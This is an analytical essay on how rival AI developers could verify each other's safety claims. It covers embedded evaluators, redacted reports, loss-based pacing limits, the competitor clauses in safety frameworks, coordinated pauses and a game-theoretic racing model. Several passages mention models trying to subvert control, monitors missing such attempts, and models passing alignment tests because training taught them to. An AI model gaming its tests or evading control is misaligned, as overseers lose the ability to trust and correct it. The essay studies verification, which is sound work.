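Much of the criticism concerns conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

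Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told an evaluator that managers had shortened a round of safety testing to meet a launch date, Apollo could look for the dates in the records it has permission to see. If it found nothing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could tell the public that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the allegation.

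OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomes the pilots and considers the evaluators credible, but argues the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. The shortfall is hard to dispute, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

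The restrictions matter more to a rival, who wants to know how the company behaves, than to someone who only wants to know how a model behaves. Conversations and messages often reveal pressure to release a product early. But an evaluator who could read Slack would also see South's product plans, computing shortages and research ideas. OpenAI's caution is therefore not necessarily a sign of guilt, and neither was Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors.

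Money and career prospects can weaken independence as well. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such work could still make the model safer, but a competitor has less reason to rely on an assessor that works mainly for the host's researchers.

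Unlike the other evaluators, METR has a position inside both companies, so it could ask them the same questions and compare their answers without giving either company the other's documents. This would be closer to reciprocal review than two unrelated reports would be. But a small group of people would then know sensitive things about both leaders in the race, and each company would have to trust METR to pass nothing to the other.

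### What METR could report about Anthropic

More is known about the results of METR's work at Anthropic, because its report is already public. METR said that it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

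Readers can be fairly confident that METR saw much more than the public did and that its conclusions are its own, but they can't check whether those conclusions follow from the evidence. This matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain about it. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different view from the same material.

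The payoff example can show how much this matters. In the previous section, an inspection that a careful developer passed 90% of the time and a careless one passed 30% of the time raised North's confidence from 50% to 75%. Now an evaluator does the inspection, and North thinks there is a probability *q* that the evaluator saw enough to tell the two kinds of developer apart. If the evaluator did not see enough, suppose that South gets a good report 90% of the time regardless of its conduct. After a good report, North's confidence that South is taking care is

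0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)) = 0.9 / (1.8 − 0.6*q*).

This exceeds North's required 60% only if *q* is greater than 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why evaluators insist on the right to describe the limits of their reviews. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency". Without it, North would have to guess at *q*, and a company with poor practices could get the same favourable report as a careful one by restricting what the evaluator saw.

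Also, METR was studying how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating, rather than whether the company had kept a promise to slow down. That is close to asking how strong its future models will be. NPR described the finding as Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly, and said this had raised concern about how close the top companies were to AI that builds more powerful models by itself. A rival would learn something from that description alone, without the supporting evidence. It might conclude that the danger was real and support a common limit, or just as easily conclude that Anthropic was increasing its lead and put more of its own researchers on automation.

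Anthropic had already voluntarily released similar information in its September post, which included measures of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is a warning to regulators about the pace of automation, and competitors can also use the figure as a benchmark for their own.

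### Whether safety claims are precise enough to verify

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests because training made it safer or because training taught it to do well on them. Nobody can confidently predict how dangerous models will be even a few months ahead, because progress might suddenly speed up.

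Cotra proposes that evaluators spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence. They would develop hypotheses about a risk, investigate them inside the company, and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. She expects this to help rival companies directly. Researchers at AI companies already read one another's public reports to learn how others handle problems such as monitoring, but the reports rarely contain enough detail to copy a method and test it on their own models. According to Cotra, people have tried to share such evidence privately between companies and found it very difficult for social and legal reasons. Publication would also let outside scientists take part and make it easier to spot a weak or overly friendly evaluator.

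Anthropic's redactions show how hard it will be for rivals to check each other's results, since the details needed to reproduce a result are often the ones that would help a rival build a better model. A company could probably publish a method for detecting deceptive reasoning safely, but evidence that AI has doubled the speed of some part of training would be much harder to justify publishing to shareholders, and perhaps to anyone worried about the race.

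Cotra's objection applies most strongly to broad statements such as "this model is safe enough". Some narrower claims are easier to check. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, contains four narrower claims. One is that models have not attempted to subvert control during internal use. Apollo can search the records for attempts, and a single clear case would refute the claim, but finding none would mean little if the monitors had missed some. Another is that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, and how much that result shows depends on how strong the tests are. A third, that training gave models no incentive to subvert control, is even harder to check because it requires a theory of what models learn from their rewards.

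Claims about a company's conduct can be even simpler to check. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. An evaluator with access to the computing records could establish when the slowdown began, how long it lasted and whether the company quietly moved the work elsewhere. The evaluator would need a science of alignment only to judge whether the slowdown was long enough to make the models safe. A rival deciding whether to match the slowdown mostly needs to know that it happened.

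OpenAI's first pilots concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to provide that assurance. A rival's chief executive who reads the pilots' reports next year may learn that outsiders found certain tests sound and certain monitors weak. That might justify copying the better tests, but it would give little reason to delay a major release unless the companies had also promised to hold back and asked the evaluators to check that they did.

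### Finding a measure of progress

A company that promises to hold back has to specify what it will hold back from. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would combine risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with limits on speed. He suggested, for example, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator could easily check the length of the wait, but it is harder to decide whether a model is "much stronger". Without an agreed definition, a company could describe almost any new model as a modest improvement.

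OpenAI offered a measure that month. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, recommended that developers compare models by how well they predict text. Models first learn this during pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning. At each step a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of *N* tokens its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

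*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity, *L*, of zero. Raising *e* to the power *L* gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

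Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss is attractive to evaluators because it is a number produced by a fixed procedure, which leaves less to argue about than a written safety case.

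Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his reply on 4 December. He agreed that loss was an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, the drawbacks are that loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning, that companies can change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, and that a cap on loss might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. The summary also lists some of Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with a general capability index called AECI.

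| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with about the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining.

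A cap might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates the effect from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities grew 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that if closed models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He doubts that the result would carry over neatly, since companies under a cap would put much more effort into the methods that it didn't restrict.

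In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Their definition deliberately errs towards counting safety work as capability work, because a company could otherwise relabel its research to escape the limit. However, an evaluator enforcing the limit would need a detailed account of how the company uses its computers, which is much more revealing than one number per model.

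### What the published figures reveal about the race

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), shows how much outsiders can learn from the figures. In the results OpenAI released for 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

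OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. A rival can calculate that going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate but a little more than five months at the new one. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model, which Mowshowitz points out is well ahead of GPT-6.2. So competitors now know that OpenAI has a stronger internal model and roughly how much stronger its pretraining is.

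The trend could also mislead them. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. If so, a competitor might rush to match a leap that never happened. OpenAI concedes that its test data were limited, but Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement method explains the acceleration.

The figures show whether each company is speeding up, but not which has the better model. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their models on their own private code, so, as oaoage notes, readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan gave competitors more useful information when he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. A rival that had attributed Anthropic's success to enormous computing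 power would now have to credit better methods, and might look harder for them.

Anthropic's disclosure came 12 days after OpenAI's, and Kaplan described it as responding in kind. A month earlier, Anthropic had redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he says he has no private information. If he is right, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to publish a kind of data it had been protecting. Askell and colleagues suggested in 2019 that rivals could increase openness in small steps like this. The two companies have not yet agreed on any limit.

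A common limit would probably require the ranking that the companies have avoided. Suppose an evaluator scores North at 0.78 and South at 0.83 on the same text, and a proposed agreement would require each company to stop when its score falls to 0.75 until its monitoring improves. North is 0.03 from the limit and South is 0.08 away. If they progress at the same rate and neither finishes the monitoring work early, North will reach the limit first and wait while South catches up. South therefore has a reason to sign, but North would be giving up its lead. Both companies would also learn exactly how large that lead was from the scores used to enforce the agreement.

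## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and the safeguards it will apply when it finds them. All three frameworks let the company take its competitors into account. A review could therefore change what a company's own rules require, as well as how much one chief executive trusts another.

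### How the clauses came about

Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, depended very little on competitors. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), describes a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

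In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

A complete rewrite in February 2026 replaced that clause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive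 cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Careful competitors.** If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor at or near this level can make that kind of argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
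- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, of December 2023, had no clause about competitors. The company added one in April 2025 under the heading "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another company develops or releases a model at one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

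In a less prominent passage, OpenAI asks its safety advisers to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The conditions about announcing a change and staying ahead of the rival do not apply to that routine judgement, so a competitor's lax safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk clause.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

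Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. The February 2025 version made the company's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, of September 2025, dropped that line, but Williams and colleagues quote two passages that keep some of the idea. According to one, certain safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry uses them. The other allows weaker security for a model whose abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker protection.

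OpenAI's 2018 Charter, as quoted by Felstead, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Artificial general intelligence here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

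### Three findings about a rival

Suppose a reviewer examines one of a company's rivals and tells the company in confidence that the rival is ahead and careful, ahead and careless, or far behind. The table shows what the company would then be expected to do under each text. The entries for Anthropic assume that it has a highly capable model of its own.

| | Ahead and careful | Ahead and careless | Far behind |
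|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's policy** | Requires Anthropic to match the rival's protections, with delay if needed, provided all other close competitors are careful too | Permits restraint but does not require it | Requires delay until the safety argument is strong, provided no other competitor is close |
| **OpenAI's framework** | Keeps the usual safeguards | Permits weaker safeguards, under conditions | Keeps the usual safeguards |
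| **Google DeepMind's framework** | Keeps the usual safeguards | Permits weaker security if the rival's model is public and about as capable | Keeps the usual safeguards |
| **OpenAI's Charter** | Requires OpenAI to stop competing and help, if the rival is close to general intelligence | Makes no promise | Makes no promise |

A good report about a leading rival may not require Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's promise concerns the level of protection, so it need not slow down if its own safeguards are already as strong. The promise also depends on every close competitor. If Anthropic were 90% confident that each of four competitors was careful, and the four judgements were independent, it would be only about 66% confident that all four were, which is hardly strong evidence. One company that refused to be reviewed could keep the promise from taking effect, however well the others did.

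The Charter would require far more, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI. A review of the rival's safety work could help OpenAI judge whether it is safety-conscious, but judging how close it is requires the information a leader would least like to share. The promise is also in tension with OpenAI's pursuit of self-improving AI to stay at the frontier, because a company that expected to stand aside for a careful leader would have less reason to pursue it.

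The finding that a rival is ahead and careless is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that review will slow a race. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards only after rigorous confirmation that the rival lacks comparable ones. That confirmation is very hard to get without access to the rival, but a reciprocal review could provide it. OpenAI could still remain as cautious as before, but it would have one less obstacle to relaxing its safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause is narrower. It refers to publicly available models, so a confidential finding about a rival's unreleased model would not satisfy it.

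Anthropic's current policy no longer has a general clause about lowering required safeguards, but it lets the company justify going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models are already dangerous. The company must then publish an analysis that includes what it knows about competitors' current and future abilities and protections. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve. These requirements make it harder to go ahead on this ground, but they also give Anthropic a reason to find out how far along its rivals are.

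Only Anthropic's policy requires a developer to hold back if it discovers that it has a large lead. Researchers can use a formal model of racing to study how a leader will respond to learning the size of the gap, but Anthropic has promised its response in advance. That promise gives a laggard a reason to look weaker than it is, since evidence that it was catching up would release Anthropic from the delay. Anthropic could also escape the duty by never collecting clear evidence that it leads.

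Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. Tests of released models, like those done in 2025, would not help much, because the two strongest promises depend on what competitors will soon have. But the promise to copy a better safeguard has no capability threshold and doesn't require knowing who is ahead, so a modest review of a rival's monitoring or jailbreak defences could trigger it now.

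### When matching a weaker rival makes sense

The case for comparing oneself with competitors is fairly intuitive. If a terrorist can already get detailed help with a biological weapon from another company's model, refusing the same help may take time and money without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues accept this logic in principle and compare it to biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already study adds relatively little risk.

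They then say that, before relying on it, a company would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company could be wrong about any of these. Rivals may publicly exaggerate what their models can do, and they may keep some safeguards secret. Companies have limited knowledge even of their own models. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them.

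Mutual review would reduce errors in the first two steps. A company that wrongly believed its rival was careless would lose its excuse for relaxing its own safeguards. But the third step depends on facts that inspecting a rival cannot settle. For deliberate misuse, the argument holds only if malicious users know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable. They consider the third unlikely because two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

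The argument is weaker still for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms people in proportion to how many use it. If a careless rival has 10 million users and a company with 200 million copies its standards, 210 million people are exposed, however similar the two products are. The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with each unsafe model. If one model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second with the same, independent risk raises the total chance to almost 2%, and it could be higher if the models interact.

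Even if every company made these judgements perfectly, standards could still fall. If one company abandoned a safeguard, all the others would have grounds to weaken theirs at about the same time, and the least responsible developer would then set the standard for everybody. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the offender limits the drop, but OpenAI could meet that condition with very weak safeguards if the offender's were weaker still.

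Or the decline might be gradual. Each company judges whether its own change is small, and there may be nobody responsible for the total. If six companies each made two changes, and each change raised total risk by 5%, total risk would rise by about 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80), even though all 12 decisions could look reasonable on their own. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it is especially plausible when no regulator is monitoring total risk.

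They also warn of legal trouble. A company that installs a safeguard and later removes it because a competitor has none would struggle to convince a court that the danger was unforeseeable. Arguing that the harm would have happened anyway might not help either, since some courts have held each of several asbestos employers liable for a worker's illness even though exposure at the others would have been enough to cause it.

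### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies its 2026 rewrite by saying that total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

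The reply has some force, but it is strongest when a careless rival is close behind. If the rival is far behind, the leader can pause without losing its lead, which is why Anthropic's own lead clause makes sense. If the rival is already far ahead, the careful company has no lead to lose by pausing, so the argument has to rest on the good that company does from second place. A developer that uses this argument is therefore relying on beliefs about its rival's caution and their relative positions, whether or not it has checked them.

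Every company can also make the same argument about its rivals. If North and South each think they are the more responsible company, at least one of them is wrong. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may well overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. The best argument for reciprocal review in this setting is probably that it could correct this error.

Verification might also save companies some of the money they now spend guarding against each other. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers with AI capable of automating research protect their models against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves.

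Companies sometimes hold back alone. In August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. In November, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Both companies attributed these steps to the state of their own models and safeguards, not to anything they had learned about a rival.

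These pauses suggest that a leading developer can accept some delay for the sake of caution without assurance from its competitors. They are weaker evidence that it could accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it. A company that pauses general release may still train its next model or use the current one internally.

### Coordinated pausing

Under the marginal-risk clauses, developers may be allowed to relax their safeguards after bad news about a rival. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that such news should make every developer more careful. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If the tests found one, the model's developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the problem, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety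 thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, let a single auditor test all their models, or act under a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as a serious obstacle. Felstead argues that such pauses would provide time to investigate and would avoid escalation.

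In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused work on it. Under a coordinated scheme, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would also have had to stop any training likely to produce similar hacking skills until the companies had agreed on adequate defences.

A leader loses much less from a joint pause than from stopping alone. If North is three months ahead and pauses for two months, its lead falls to one month if South keeps working but stays at three if South pauses too. South has less reason to join, because it would give up a chance to catch up and stop work over an ability its own models may not yet have. It might still accept if it expects to be the one that fails a later test, or if it believes North's warning about the danger.

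North and South cannot simply take each other's word, however. Reviewers would have to see tests of unreleased models and check that the testers tried hard to bring out dangerous behaviour, since a developer could avoid a pause by testing badly. They would need computing records to confirm that the other developers had stopped. Someone would also have to define "related" work. Training a model to write better software tends to make it better at breaking into software, so a broad definition could halt much of a company's research, while a narrow one would be easy to evade. An assessor trusted by all the companies would have to decide when the new precautions were good enough for work to resume. Embedded evaluators could do much of this, but the pilots of 2026 do not give them that authority.

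A warning that North's newest model can break into well-defended systems unaided would also reveal to South that North has a very capable model, and roughly what kind of capability to aim for. A single auditor could hide the source by telling all participants to pause without naming the company that failed. With five developers, the four that passed could only guess which one failed, but if there were only two, the one that passed would know it was the other.

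## A formal model of rivals who learn who is ahead

A developer that warns its rivals about a dangerous new model also tells them how capable its models have become. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how such knowledge changes behaviour when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing every team's capability can be more or less safe than each team knowing only its own, depending on how much teams mind losing and how much they can gain by cutting corners.

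### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team in the model has a fixed capability *c*, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and a ceiling *m*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk.

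Suppose North has a capability of 0.8 and South has 0.6. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, North wins 0.3 to 0.1. If South cuts its safety to 0.2, it wins 0.4 to 0.3, but its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, and the ceiling *m* determines how much of the gap in ability that point can close. If *m* is 1, one point is enough to bring the least capable possible team level with the most capable. If *m* is 4, it closes only a quarter of the gap, so ability matters much more than recklessness.

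A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity between companies could come from dislike, but also from lost revenue or a belief that the other company would misuse the technology.

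The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They can get there by repeatedly trimming their precautions a little in response to one another, until no team gains from cutting further.

### What each team knows

With two teams, the equilibrium is simple enough to work out by hand. In every case, North weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly more dangerous AI.

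**Nobody knows anything.** North and South don't even know their own capabilities, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If North cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning gives North *s* on average and losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more. But in the half of all races that North would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when *es*/*m* = 1/2, which gives

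*s* = *m*/(2*e*).

**Each team knows its own capability.** A strong team can now afford more precautions than a weak one. North wins with probability *c*/*m*, so a small cut in safety costs it ε*c*/*m*. The cut also takes it past slightly more capable versions of South. If safety rises with capability at a rate *s*′, scores rise at a rate of only 1 − *s*′, so the cut raises North's chance of winning by ε/((1 − *s*′)*m*). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *es* = *c*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is

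*s* = *c*/(1 + *e*).

**Both capabilities are public.** Suppose North leads by a gap *g* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, South must choose a safety level just below *s* − *g*. South then gets about *s* − *g* from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting North win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *es* is no more than *g*, so the highest safety North can choose without inviting a challenge is

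*s* = *g*/*e*.

All three results are capped at 1, which means complete safety. The average risk of disaster then follows from how likely each capability or gap is.

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***m* = 1, *e* = 1** | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| ***m* = 4, *e* = 1** | 0 | 1/12 (8%) | 11/48 (23%) |
| ***m* = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |

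The top row is the easiest to check. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 2/3. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner's safety averages half of that, or 1/3. The average gap between the two teams' capabilities is also 1/3, so the winner's average safety is the same when capabilities are public.

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own strength. A team that can't tell whether it is weak enough to need to gamble behaves like an average one. This case is hard to apply to AI companies, which measure their own models constantly. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the assumption was more plausible in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. For today's developers, the useful comparison is between the two right-hand columns.

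### Large leads and near-ties

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally increases the danger. This is an average effect, and publicity makes some races much safer and others much more dangerous.

Suppose *m* = 1, *e* = 1 and North's capability is 0.8. If North knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster, whatever South's capability is. Suppose instead that both capabilities are public. If South is at 0.1, the gap is 0.7 and North can raise its safety to 0.7, which cuts the risk to 30%. If South is at 0.75, the gap is only 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%. At full enmity, disclosure makes the winner more careful if the loser is less than half as capable, and less careful otherwise.

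When *m* is no more than 1, these effects cancel out exactly, so the top row shows no difference. Armstrong and his co-authors write that secrecy is safer than publicity at maximum enmity, but under their own formulas for two teams, this is true only when *m* is above 1. At *m* = 4 and maximum enmity, any gap of 1 or more allows complete safety, so a gap of 3 brings no further benefit, while a near-tie remains just as dangerous. Secrecy also becomes much safer, because a team takes risks only if its capability is below 2, and both teams fall below that level only a quarter of the time.

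Lower enmity favours publicity. At *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, because losing isn't bad enough for the laggard to justify a large risk. Publicity is then safer up to an *m* of about 1.67, and secrecy is safer beyond that. So two companies that could accept each other's success have less to fear from revealing their positions, at least if cutting corners brings a large advantage.

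Adding competitors makes near-ties at the front more common. With *m* = 4 and *e* = 1, the risk with five teams is 20% if no team knows any capabilities, even its own (against 0% with two teams), 33% if each knows only its own (against 8%) and 45% if all capabilities are public (against 23%). The one exception is at *m* = 4 and *e* = 0.5 when teams know only their own capabilities, where five teams are slightly safer than two (4.0% against 4.7%) because the best of five is rarely weak enough to take risks.

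Anthropic's promise to delay when it clearly leads fits this pattern, but in a near-tie its policy requires restraint only if it has strong evidence that every close competitor is careful.

### Agreements and visible safety

The race in the model happens once. Nobody can punish a company next year for cutting corners today, and the teams make no agreements.

These assumptions matter most in the case where publicity looks worst. Suppose North and South have equal capabilities and *e* is 1. Their race drives both safety levels to zero, so disaster is certain and each gets nothing. If both maintained complete safety, each would have a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But if South secretly cut its safety level to 0.99, it would be certain to win and its expected payoff would rise to 0.99. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the prospects for cooperation would look much better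 if North could see South's cut in time to match it. Rivals therefore lose most from racing, and gain most from a verifiable agreement, when they are nearly tied.

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out, especially when developers are strongly tempted to cut corners. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can hinder the trust an agreement would require.

*The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition over several rounds, includes a bargain of this kind, in which the laggard promises not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement because both sides prefer it to a race. When being first is very valuable, though, whether they can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them. Two companies would need to know roughly where they stood relative to each other to judge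 whether such a bargain was open to them.

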